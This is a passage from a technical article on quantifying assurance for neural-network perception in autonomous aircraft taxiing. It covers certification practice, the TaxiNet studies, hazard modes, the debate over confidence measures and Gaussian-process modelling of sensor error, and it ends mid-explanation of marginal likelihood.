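# Quantifying assurance for learned perception in autonomous aircraft, with Gaussian process uncertainty

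## Learned perception in aircraft and why assuring it is hard

Learned perception is the use of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, to turn raw sensor data into facts that other software can act on. In an aircraft, the sensor is often a camera and the fact is often a position, such as the distance from the middle of the runway. Engineers use learning because nobody has written rules that find a painted line in every light and weather. They choose a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and collect images for which they know the right answer. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the weights until the function's answers are close to the right ones. Software that gets its behaviour this way is a *learning-enabled component*, and an aircraft that contains at least one is a *learning-enabled system*.

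Assurance means justified confidence that a component or system does what people rely on it to do. An aircraft builder must justify that confidence to the regulator in a way that others can check. Aviation has an established method for doing this with ordinary software, but it works poorly for learned software. The problem arises even in taxiing, which is slow and looks simple.

### From a camera frame to the nose wheel

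In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019) studied an uncrewed aircraft that taxis without a pilot's input. Its software is a pipeline of the kind common in autonomous vehicles, where each function feeds the next. Perception turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings, and localisation works out where the vehicle is. Planning then chooses actions to reach the goal, and control turns them into steering and throttle movements.

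A camera on the wing, pointing toward the nose, captures a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers at three colour values per pixel. These go into a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, so that a stripe of paint produces a similar response wherever it appears. The network has roughly 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. It estimates the *cross-track error*, the sideways distance of the nose wheel from the centreline, negative to the left and positive to the right. In the follow-up paper by Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, the network also estimates the *heading error*, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway's direction. These two estimates cover perception and most of localisation. Little planning is needed because the path is the centreline.

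The steering is conventional. A proportional-integral-derivative controller computes its command from the present error, the error accumulated so far and the rate at which the error is changing. For a single error *e*(*t*) the command is

*u*(*t*) = *K*ₚ *e*(*t*) + *K*ᵢ ∫ *e*(*t*) d*t* + *K*_d d*e*/d*t*,

where an engineer picks the three constants *K*. The wheel turns, the aircraft moves, and the next frame shows the runway from a slightly different place. This cycle is the *closed loop*.

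Suppose the nose wheel is 1 m left of the line, so the true value is −1, and the network outputs +0.5. The *sensor error*, the estimate minus the true value, is then +1.5 m, and the controller steers left, away from the line. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses an example taxi speed of 25 knots, nearly 13 m per second. At that speed, a heading five degrees off carries the aircraft sideways by more than a metre every second. One bad frame does little harm if the next is good, but a run of frames with errors in the same direction can steer the aircraft onto the grass.

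### How engineers assure ordinary airborne software

The conventional process starts from possible harm. Engineers list the ways in which a function could fail and work out what each would do to the aircraft and the people in it. For transport aircraft the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pairs the severity of each outcome with an allowed rate in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

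| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |

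The last row allows one event in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe.

The main hazard for the taxiing aircraft is a runway excursion, in which the aircraft leaves the pavement. The severity of an excursion is hard to judge because the aircraft can end up in soft grass or in a ditch. The Brazilian, European, US and Canadian aviation authorities began examining this question in December 2017 and released their joint paper, *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification*, in November 2024.

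Rates like these suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software instead goes wrong because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and the FAA guidance distinguishes such errors from failures. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it points to *development assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The usual standard for software is DO-178C, an industry document that the FAA recognises. The severity of the possible consequences determines the development assurance level, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Nobody measures a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for level A code, so regulators accept the rigour of the development work instead.

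The level depends on what the aircraft does with the output. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, considered a network that detects runway signs. If the system only reads the signs aloud to a pilot, it can be level D. If it brakes the aircraft at a "do not enter" sign and the pilot can override it, they put it at level C. The same network would need level B or A on a fully autonomous aircraft that steers by the signs.

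Rigour here largely means being able to trace code back to requirements. Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that engineers refine requirements into a specification, then a design, then code, and show at each step how the result traces back to the requirements. For example, a hypothetical requirement might be that the system shall brake if the aircraft is moving and its cross-track error exceeds 2 m in either direction. Some lines of code implement this requirement, and some tests exercise those lines. A reviewer can start from any line and find the requirement that justifies it.

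Engineers also measure how much of the code the tests reached. For the most critical software, they must show that every condition in a decision takes both values and affects the outcome on its own. Three tests do this for the braking rule: moving and 2.5 m off, stationary and 2.5 m off, and moving and 1 m off. Measuring coverage helps demonstrate the "absence of unintended functions", according to the standard's companion guidance, quoted in slides from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020). If no requirement-based test reaches a piece of code, someone has to explain why it is there.

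### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The program that runs a neural network would easily pass this last check. It mostly multiplies and adds, with very few branches, so a handful of images is enough to execute every line. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and the optimiser set them all together to reduce the average error over the training images. Goodloe describes this as "the data is the algorithm". No requirement maps to any particular one of the two million weights.

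According to Goodloe, learned perception lacks an *actionable specification*, a statement precise enough to check behaviour against. Many gigabytes of bird photographs do not specify what a hummingbird is. Without such a specification, testers cannot show that the network performs its intended function and nothing else. Some researchers have proposed new coverage measures, such as requiring tests to activate every neuron, but Goodloe objects that such coverage is easy to reach and means little.

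Cross-track error is easier to specify than hummingbirds because the right answer is a length, which a simulator or a survey can supply. An engineer can require, for example, that the network's estimate lie within half a metre of the truth. The inputs are harder to specify, because nobody can define the set of all images that count as a runway seen from one metre left of the centreline, with every shadow, tyre mark and wet patch. Tests can only sample that set, so they support a statistical conclusion at best. This is why confidence in such a network is expressed as a probability, called an *assurance measure*, and not only as a record of careful work.

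The old process can be partly extended to learned perception. Dmitriev and colleagues treated the training images as part of the requirements, had people review them, and concluded that their sign detector could meet the development and verification objectives for level D. The detector found more than 99% of the signs in its test images, against a requirement of 95%. From level C upward, they had difficulty with the objectives on structural coverage and low-level requirements, for which they had only candidate substitutes still under evaluation. The demonstration was small, with 500 simulated images and about 50 real ones. Its accuracy figure is also not a failure rate per flight hour. A camera that delivers ten frames a second, with one sign in each, could produce up to 360 misses an hour at 99% accuracy. Most would be harmless if the detector got the neighbouring frames right, but we can't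 tell from the percentage alone whether it would.

The mismatch persists. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) still describes gaps that must close before AI-based systems reach the integrity of conventional ones. An aviation standard for machine learning was still in development when Kirov described it in the 2026 conference keynote *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*.

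### Assurance cases

When no standard fits, a builder can make an *assurance case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. For the taxiing aircraft, the top claim might be that it stays on the pavement while taxiing in daylight. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the cross-track error stays under 2 m, that the network's estimates are accurate enough to keep it there, and that the brakes act in time if the estimates are not. Each claim needs evidence, such as test results or an analysis of the controller.

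Builders usually write such an argument before the aircraft enters service and then leave it unchanged. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that an argument which needs changing after operation was invalid to begin with. That view is a poor fit for a component whose accuracy may vary with the weather. A *dynamic assurance case* therefore has quantified parts that data can update during or between operations. If fog rolls in while the aircraft taxis, the computed probability that it is within 2 m of the centreline may fall, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. Asaadi and colleagues (2020) propose updating only the numbers during a mission and revising the written argument, which exists to convince people, between missions.

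### TaxiNet and the limits of its training

Several research groups have worked on TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing network that Boeing developed. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes a version with a camera on the right wing, a network that estimates cross-track error and heading error, and a handwritten controller. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. The company gave the group's Berkeley members the network without telling them which images it was trained on, so that they would look for gaps without hints.

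A second group, from NASA Ames, Carnegie Mellon, York and Boeing, evaluated a 24-layer TaxiNet on 11,108 images. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) reports a mean absolute error of 1.185 m for cross-track error and 7.86 degrees for heading error. The cross-track figure is large relative to a 1.5 m requirement, although the two groups may have used different versions of TaxiNet. The second group's safety limit was 8 m, the point at which the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

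The aircraft in the 2019 and 2020 papers by Asaadi and colleagues looks similar. Its perception system uses the same image size and produces the same two outputs, and the same programme funded the research: Assured Autonomy, run by the US defence research agency DARPA. But the papers name the supplier only as industrial collaborators, and they describe about 100 network layers and a 2 m limit. It is safer to treat the two as different systems and not apply numbers from one to the other.

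Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator and found that it tracked the line badly in the early morning. On cloudless afternoons its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow crossed the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when they turned shadows off. When they gave the controller true positions instead of the network's estimates, it met the requirement in every case that had previously failed, so the network's errors had caused the failures. Retraining on images from a wide range of times and weather removed the dependence on time of day, which suggests that the original training images had covered too narrow a range of times.

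This hazard is called *dataset shift*, a difference between the data met in operation and the data used for training. It occurs, for example, when a network trained on images taken at noon in clear weather is used at six in the evening or in fog. The *operational design domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as Denney and Pai's example of taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in low visibility and without crosswind. Nothing guarantees that the training data cover this domain. If the domain includes fog but the training images do not, the aircraft is permitted to taxi in fog without its network having trained on it. A domain can also be defined too coarsely to separate conditions in which the network performs well from those in which it performs poorly. "Daylight, dry, no cloud" includes both noon, when TaxiNet did very well, and three in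 the afternoon, when it did poorly.

### Uncertainty from missing data and from noise

An estimate of position can be uncertain because the training data contain too few images like the current one. Many functions fit the training examples equally well but give different positions for this image. Training on more images like it reduces these differences. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic*.

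It can also be uncertain because the image does not settle the answer. Glare, rain on the lens or worn paint can make the view from half a metre left of the line almost indistinguishable from the view from one metre left. No amount of further training data cures that, though a better camera or a second sensor might. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or noise. For a sensor error *e* on an image *x*, with *f* ranging over the error models that are plausible given the data, the total variance splits in two:

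Var(*e* | *x*) = E_f[Var(*e* | *x*, *f*)] + Var_f(E[*e* | *x*, *f*]).

The first term is the noise remaining within each model, averaged over the models. The second is the disagreement between models, which shrinks with more data.

The network's weights are fixed after training, so the same image always produces the same output, as Asaadi and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper. The randomness comes from the images. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a single position of the aircraft corresponds to many possible images, depending on light, weather and the state of the camera.

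In practice the two kinds can be hard to tell apart. About 1,450 m along the runway in the simulator, another runway crosses and hides both the centreline and the edge markings, and TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway there. Retraining on generally more varied images did not fix this. Fremont and colleagues then trained with extra images from that stretch, which treats the failure as a shortage of data. Because the markings are hidden, these images can help only if something else in the frame still indicates the aircraft's position.

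## From dependability attributes to probabilities

Anyone quantifying confidence in a taxiing aircraft must first decide what to assign a probability to. In 2019, Asaadi and colleagues proposed starting from a *dependability attribute*, a general quality such as reliability, safety or correctness that justifies relying on a system. Nobody can measure reliability in general, so they attach an *assurance property* to it, which is either a specific proposition, such as "cross-track error stays under 2 m", or a specific quantity, such as the sensor error. The *assurance measure* is then the probability of the proposition or the probability distribution of the quantity.

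Engineers can find assurance properties by breaking down requirements or by drawing on the claims in an assurance argument. They keep only the properties they can reasonably quantify, so the numbers never cover the whole argument. In the 2020 paper, for example, Asaadi and colleagues treat avoiding obstacles on the runway as a separate property and leave it out.

### The taxiing example at three levels

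| Item and attribute | Assurance property | Assurance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, safety | The aircraft does not veer off the sides of the runway | Probability that cross-track error stays below half the pavement's width |
| Aircraft, reliability | Cross-track error stays under 2 m on either side | Probability that it does |
| Network, reliability | Accuracy of the estimated cross-track error | Probability distribution of the sensor error |

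The middle row makes precise the requirement that the aircraft follow the centreline. No aircraft follows it exactly, so the row includes a tolerance that makes the requirement possible to meet. The project's industrial partners got their performance objectives from working professional pilots.

An aircraft within 2 m of the centerline is on the pavement, so the probability of staying on the pavement is at least as high as the probability of staying within 2 m. An aircraft that breaks the 2 m limit may still be well inside the pavement edge. On a runway 30 m wide, the nose wheel would have to move another 13 m to reach the edge, although the main wheels sit further out and would reach it sooner. A 5% chance of breaking the limit therefore shows only that the chance of leaving the pavement sideways is at most about 5%, which is far above the rates the FAA assigns to serious outcomes.

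The time span also matters, because the aircraft has to stay within its limits for the whole taxi. Even if the probability of doing so is high at each moment, the probability over the whole run can still be low. If a taxi run consisted of 60 independent stretches, each with a 1% chance of the aircraft exceeding its limits, the chance of staying within them throughout would be 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

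In their 2020 definitions, Asaadi and colleagues hold that if a property itself contains a probability, such as "the chance of breaking the limit on a run is below one in a thousand", its assurance measure can only be 0 or 1. This restriction is doubtful. Presumably they reason that the statement is either true or false, but so is the statement that the aircraft is within 2 m right now, and they accept 95% confidence in that. An engineer who has seen 2,000 clean runs can be fairly sure that the chance is below one in a thousand without being certain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) allows claims of this form, such as 95% confidence that reliability exceeds some figure.

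### What makes a learned sensor good

Asaadi and colleagues treat the network as a software sensor. It should be running when the aircraft needs it and give good estimates while it works. If it stops working, it should give no output or an explicit error. A neural network alone doesn't meet this last requirement, because it returns a number for any image of the right size, even one of a hangar wall.

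To describe good estimates, the paper adapts four terms from metrology, the science of measurement. *Accuracy* is the closeness of the estimates to the true values over all inputs. Metrologists do not give accuracy a number, but call an instrument more accurate when its error is smaller, so the paper works with the sensor error. This error can be computed in training and validation, where the true value is available, but has to be predicted in operation if the true value is unavailable.

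*Precision* is how much repeated estimates for the same input vary. A laser rangefinder that measures the distance to the same wall ten times gives ten slightly different readings. The taxiing network, with its weights fixed, always gives the same estimate for the same image. A useless network that always answered "1.7 m" would also have zero spread, so the paper concludes that precision has no meaningful interpretation for a single image. We can get a useful quantity by repeating the position instead of the image. For example, we could park the aircraft 1 m left of the line, photograph the runway in different light, and see how much the estimates vary. In the paper's terms, that variation is part of the sensor error.

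*Stability* concerns drift, or how the sensor error changes over a sequence of images in the order the camera took them. *Robustness* concerns how much the estimates vary in response to abnormal inputs, such as images taken through a muddy lens.

Of these four, the paper quantifies only accuracy, and it leaves out stability and robustness for lack of space. The assurance measure for accuracy is the distribution of the sensor error, from which an engineer can compute the probability of meeting any required bound. Suppose that for one image the predicted error is normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 m, and the requirement is an error of less than 0.5 m in either direction. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of meeting it is

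Φ((0.5 − 0.2)/0.4) − Φ((−0.5 − 0.2)/0.4) = Φ(0.75) − Φ(−1.75) ≈ 0.73.

The project had no accuracy requirement, so the paper reports the error distributions themselves and treats their variance as a sign of confidence in the sensor's accuracy. This interpretation needs care, because low variance means only that we know the error well. If a narrow distribution is centred on 3 m, for example, we can be very confident that the sensor is off by about 3 m. Only the probability of meeting a bound tells us whether the error is acceptable.

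### Parametric and non-parametric quantification

The paper describes two Bayesian ways to get such a distribution from data. In the parametric way, an analyst picks a family of distributions *M*ᵢ, such as the normal distributions, and assumes that the quantity of interest *A* follows a member of it:

*A* ~ Pr(*A* | *θ*, *M*ᵢ).

The parameters *θ*, here the mean and the variance, are unknown. The analyst states a prior belief about them and updates it on the observed evidence *E* with Bayes' theorem:

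Pr(*θ* | *E*, *M*ᵢ) = Pr(*E* | *θ*, *M*ᵢ) Pr(*θ* | *M*ᵢ) / Pr(*E* | *M*ᵢ).

For example, suppose that sensor errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 0.5 m and an unknown mean. The prior for the mean is normal around zero, also with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The analyst then observes 25 errors that average 0.3 m. The posterior for the mean is centred on 0.29 m with a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The predicted error for the next image has the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.51 m.

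That prediction is the same for every image, whether it shows a clear noon or thick fog. In the non-parametric approach, the unknown is a function from images to errors, and the prior is a distribution over such functions. The paper uses a Gaussian process as this prior. Its prediction depends on the image, so its uncertainty can be low for one frame and high for the next. A non-parametric model can still have parameters, but it does not force the data into a form with a small, fixed number of them. This flexibility requires more computation.

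The paper slightly overstates the contrast when it describes the parametric posterior as conditioned only on the observed errors. That is true of the simple version above, but ordinary linear regression is parametric and also uses the inputs. The better reason to use a Gaussian process is that nobody knows what shape the relation between runway images and errors should have. The paper leaves the comparison with other flexible models to future work.

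### From sensor errors to hazards

An error distribution alone does not measure harm. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, connect error to harm by comparing the size of an error with three limits. The first is the largest error that still counts as accurate. The second is the requirement, a looser limit beyond which the component has failed. The third is a safety threshold, which engineers derive from what the whole system can tolerate and which is not necessarily looser than the other two.

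Suppose an estimate counts as accurate if its error is within 0.3 m, and the requirement allows errors up to 0.5 m, but an analysis of the aircraft shows that errors above 0.4 m can cause an excursion. An error of 0.45 m then meets the requirement but is still hazardous. On a narrower taxiway, the safety threshold might be 0.2 m, so even an accurate estimate could be hazardous.

A *hazard contribution mode* is a way in which a component's output can lead the system into a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues sort the modes by whether the output is accurate and whether the developers could have expected it from validation:

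| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car measures its distance from a lane marking correctly, but road workers have removed that marking and its traces mislead the car |
| Expected with error | On a normal road, small errors from the sensor and its mounting add up, the car places the lane edge too far away and drifts across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left, which its training rewarded as the best way to avoid a collision, but the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
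| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The ways a component can contribute to a hazard differ from its failure modes, since it can contribute without failing, and many failures are harmless. Smith and colleagues propose assurance measures as one defence, because the system can disengage the component if confidence in a property drops. This works best when the hazard arises from an error in the component's output. If an accurate output contributes to the hazard, an accuracy measure can be high even when the danger is greatest.

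How often that happens depends on how the error calculation defines the true value. If the developers labelled training images by the visible paint, a network that follows an old line has zero error, but if they used the surveyed centreline, the same output has a large error that the measure can register. The taxiing project took its true values from the simulator's internal variables, which avoids this version of the problem as long as those variables describe the correct line.

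The modes guide analysts but have no probabilities attached. Smith and colleagues chose the safety threshold in their diagram arbitrarily, and they note that a component's contribution to a hazard often depends on the other components. In taxiing, the most obvious of these is the controller. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that an aircraft can still break the 2 m limit when its network estimates cross-track error accurately. A gust of wind, a slippery surface or a badly tuned controller can each cause this.

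The order of the errors matters too. Suppose a simplified aircraft receives ten estimates a second of its distance from the line and, after each, moves sideways by 5% of the estimated distance to correct its position. If the sensor error is always +1 m, the aircraft settles 1 m to the left, where the estimate reads zero. If the error alternates between +1 m and −1 m, the aircraft wobbles by less than 3 cm, even though the average size of the error is still 1 m. A moderately inaccurate sensor can therefore keep the aircraft safe, while a more accurate one with a persistent bias pushes it to one side. The 2019 paper did not quantify stability or how errors follow one another. Turning sensor error into a probability of staying within 2 m requires a model of how the aircraft moves over time, which the 2020 paper supplies.

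### The dispute over quantified confidence

Two of the three authors had tried to quantify assurance before. In *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* (2011), Denney, Pai and Habli computed confidence using a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain variables with probabilities on the links, that roughly mirrored the structure of the written argument. Experts rated each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale, from very low (0–20%) to very high (80–100%). Each claim higher up got a weighted average of the ratings beneath it.

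Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined this and eleven similar techniques and found counterexamples to nine. Their counterexample to the 2011 method involves a pitot probe, the tube with which an aircraft senses airspeed. They rebuilt the published network and supposed that the probe had been observed to fail more often than the argument allowed. Confidence in the top claim fell only from high to medium. In their reconstruction, the probe had a quarter of the weight at the last step, so even its complete failure could lower the average by at most a quarter of the scale. Averaging lets strengths elsewhere offset the probe's failure, which they cannot do in an aircraft that depends on the probe.

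A second counterexample concerns a technique that scores the evidence for and against each claim separately. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument covering many hazards, in which the evidence about one hazard was worthless, and the safety claim still scored 0.765 out of 1. They then redefined nineteen of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. They also pointed out that nobody has trustworthy data on how strongly a formal proof, for example, supports a claim, and that few of the proposals state how much confidence is enough to put a system into service.

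By 2020 Asaadi and colleagues had moved away from such methods. They described these methods as focused on the argument rather than the system, and as hard to validate because they rely on subjective data. They now use the written argument only to break large claims into smaller ones, and they get the numbers from a model of the system that they can check against measured data.

This answers much of the critique. If the taxiing network starts to fail, its measured errors grow and the probability of meeting a bound falls, and unrelated strengths cannot offset that fall. Regrouping the hazards does not change the probability, because they are not inputs to the calculation. There is also a decision rule, under which the claim that the aircraft is within its limit no longer holds once the modelled probability that it is outside the limit reaches 30%.

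Graydon and Holloway also proposed three tests for any measure of confidence, and the new method has a mixed record on them. The first is that different assessors should get similar results from the same argument. A computer will repeat a calculation exactly, but two teams could choose different training samples or covariance functions, and the 2019 paper does not compare such choices. The second is that results should not vary widely between different but acceptable arguments for the same system. The new method does better here, although someone still has to choose the model's variables and the boundaries between their states. The third is that higher confidence should go with fewer accidents. A simulator lets researchers compare predicted errors with true ones thousands of times. This is much more evidence than the older methods offered, but it does not show whether accidents become less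 frequent as confidence rises.

The method also still relies on the engineering judgement of the industrial partners, who set the 30% threshold by weighing the risk of leaving the runway against stopping too often. The probability covers only one claim, and a full assurance case must combine it with claims about the brakes, the backup systems and the completeness of the hazard list, so the problem of combining confidence arises again for the whole case. Denney and Pai later worked on part of this link between measurement and argument by defining when a system's safety measurements are consistent with the arguments in its safety case.

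Some researchers still defend calculating confidence from the argument. Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina derive a new model in *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* and report that it gives the expected values in scenarios where earlier methods gave unrealistic ones. Bloomfield and Rushby propose judging first whether the argument is logically sound and calculating confidence only if it is, so confidence would never be calculated for a claim with a failing probe beneath it. They consider the objection about regrouping contrived, because confidence in each part should change when an argument is divided differently. They have also dropped their earlier rule of multiplying the confidence in all the subclaims, because it made confidence in the top claim very low. For example, twenty independent subclaims at 95% each give 36%.

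Bloomfield and Rushby answer the known counterexamples by reasoning about them, which cannot replace the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway had asked for. Their reply also leaves the hardest work to the people who judge soundness. They intend this, since they regard the numbers as a supplement to that judgment.

Bloomfield and Rushby do offer something that the measurement approach needs. They separate a probability inside a claim, such as a failure rate, from confidence that the claim is true, and they combine the two in a formula for overall risk:

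*R* = *P*_ok × *R*_ok + (1 − *P*_ok) × *R*_not ok.

*P*_ok is the probability that the assurance argument is correct, *R*_ok is the risk if it is correct, and *R*_not ok is the risk if it is not. Suppose a model gives a 10⁻⁵ chance of an excursion per taxi run, we are 99% sure of the argument behind the model, and the chance would be 10⁻² if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the argument, so lowering the model's figure would barely help. A probability that rests on a Gaussian process belongs in the *R*_ok term because it holds only if the process describes the sensor's errors correctly.

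## How a Gaussian process models the sensor's error

The 2019 paper uses a *Gaussian process* as its prior over functions from images to errors. By definition, the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The error on a single image therefore has a normal distribution, and the errors on two images have a two-dimensional normal distribution. The more strongly the two errors are correlated, the more knowing one narrows down the other.

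A mean function and a covariance function fully specify a Gaussian process. Asaadi and colleagues use a mean of zero, so errors to the left and to the right are equally likely under the model before any data arrive. The predictions then depend on the covariance function and the known errors.

### Conditioning on known errors

The paper uses the *squared exponential* covariance function,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−|*x* − *x*′|² / 2*ℓ*²).

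The *signal deviation* *s* is the standard deviation of the error before anyone has seen data. The *length scale* *ℓ* is roughly how far the input must move before the error can change much. The correlation between the errors at two inputs is 0.61 when the inputs are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two, and 0.0003 at four.

Let *X* stand for *n* images with known errors *E*, and *X*′ for new images with unknown errors *E*′. *K*(*X*, *X*′) is the matrix of covariances between each image in *X* and each image in *X*′. Under the model, all the errors together are Gaussian with mean zero and these covariances:

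| | *E* | *E*′ |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | *K*(*X*, *X*) | *K*(*X*, *X*′) |
| *E*′ | *K*(*X*′, *X*) | *K*(*X*′, *X*′) |

To get a prediction, split *E*′ into a part that the known errors determine and a remainder. Write *A* = *K*(*X*′, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ and let the remainder be *R* = *E*′ − *AE*. The covariance of *R* with *E* is *K*(*X*′, *X*) − *A K*(*X*, *X*), which is zero. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so learning *E* changes nothing about *R*. Since *E*′ = *AE* + *R*, the new errors given the known ones are Gaussian with

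mean = *K*(*X*′, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *E*,

covariance = *K*(*X*′, *X*′) − *K*(*X*′, *X*) *K*(*X*, *X*)⁻¹ *K*(*X*, *X*′).

The mean is a weighted sum of the known errors. The covariance is the prior covariance minus the reduction in uncertainty from the known errors. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) give the same result in *Regression*, a chapter of their standard textbook. The 2019 paper omits the leading factor *K*(*X*′, *X*) from the subtracted term. This is presumably a typing error, because without that factor the term for one new image would be a column of *n* numbers, which can't be subtracted from a single variance.

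### Turning an image into a few features

The covariance function needs a measure of distance between images, and comparing pixels gives a poor one. A cloud passing over the sun changes almost every pixel even if the aircraft hasn't moved, while moving the aircraft 20 cm sideways shifts a thin line of paint and leaves most of the grey tarmac looking the same. Two images can therefore have very different pixels even when everything that affects the network's error is similar.

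The method in the 2019 paper therefore represents each image by the outputs of the network's first fully connected layer, which combines the convolutional filters' responses from all over the image. *Principal component analysis* then finds the directions in which these outputs vary most across the samples. The engineer keeps only the leading directions, which reduces each image to a shorter list of numbers.

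The third step selects samples using a clustering method such as *k-means*, which assigns each image to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Using these groups to choose samples gives the Gaussian process a varied set rather than hundreds of nearly identical consecutive frames. Finally, the engineer computes the sensor error on each selected sample and conditions the Gaussian process on these errors.

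In operation, each new frame goes through the same layers and projection, and the formulas return a normal distribution for the network's error on that frame. Subtracting this error from the network's estimate gives a distribution for the true cross-track error.

Principal component analysis ranks features by how much they vary, not by how much they affect the error, and the paper acknowledges that it may discard features with a large impact. For instance, a feature that responds only to a crossing runway varies little over a whole taxi run because crossings are rare, but TaxiNet left the runway at one. The choice of samples also affects the predictions. The paper draws them partly from the network's training data, and networks usually make smaller errors on images they were trained on.

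Gaussian processes work better with inputs that are already few and physical. Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026), in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, use one to learn the unknown forces on a small drone from its position, velocity and attitude, and they adjust the controller's gains according to bounds on the learned model's error. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) applies the idea to perception, with a Gaussian process that predicts the perception error from the perceived state instead of from the image or its features. The drawback is that if a network outputs +0.5 m both at noon and in fog, and the rest of the perceived state is the same, the model predicts the same error and cannot account for the fog.

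### A worked example with one feature

Suppose the recipe has reduced each image to one number, *x*. The engineer sets *s* = 0.5 m and *ℓ* = 1 and assumes no noise. The network's error was 0.2 m on an image at *x* = 0 and 0.6 m on one at *x* = 2. The engineer wants to estimate its error on a new image at *x* = 1.

Each error has a prior variance of 0.25, and the covariance between the two known ones is 0.25 × *e*⁻² = 0.034. The new error has a covariance of 0.25 × *e*^(−1/2) = 0.152 with each of them. The new image lies midway between the known ones, so both known errors get the same weight, 0.152 / (0.25 + 0.034) = 0.534. The mean is 0.534 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.43 m. The variance is 0.25 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.152 = 0.088, which makes the standard deviation 0.30 m. The chance that the error is under 1 m in either direction is then about 97%. The same calculation at other inputs gives:

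| *x* | Mean error | Standard deviation | Chance of an error under 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 m | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.43 m | 0.30 m | 97.3% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.36 m | 0.40 m | 94.8% |
| 6 | 0.00 m | 0.50 m | 95.4% |

At *x* = 6, the nearest known error is four length scales away and has practically no influence, so the prediction is essentially the prior, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation *s* of 0.5 m. The 95% chance there therefore comes from the engineer's choice of *s*. With *s* = 2 m, it would be 38%, given the same observations. With *s* = 0.5 m, the chance is even slightly higher at *x* = 6 than at *x* = 3, because the mean has returned to zero.

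That drift is optimistic for a camera on a runway, because inputs far from the data include conditions such as fog that was absent from the error model's data, where the network is likely to have large errors, possibly all in one direction. The standard deviation gives a better warning than the probability, since it rises from 0.30 m to 0.50 m. Asaadi and colleagues propose using such a rise to detect dataset shift, but the standard deviation can never exceed *s*, however unusual the image.

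A larger standard deviation matters most when the aircraft is close to its limit. If the network's estimate is 1.8 m at *x* = 1, the true cross-track error has a mean of 1.37 m and a standard deviation of 0.30 m, so there is a 98% chance that the error is within 2 m. At *x* = 6, the same estimate gives only a 66% chance.

### Why large errors need not widen the uncertainty

The known errors *E* appear in the formula for the mean but not in the formula for the covariance, so for fixed *s* and *ℓ* the uncertainty depends only on where the known images lie. Rasmussen and Williams note that this is a property of Gaussian distributions. It means the uncertainty can be small even where the known errors differ widely. If the two errors in the example were +3 m and −3 m, the mean at *x* = 1 would be zero and the deviation would still be 0.30 m. The model would then give a chance of more than 99.9%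 that the error there is under 1 m, even though the network was wrong by 3 m on the images on either side.

The usual protection is to fit *s*, *ℓ* and any noise to the data. Rasmussen and Williams describe doing so by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model assigned to the observed errors in advance. Without noise, its logarithm is
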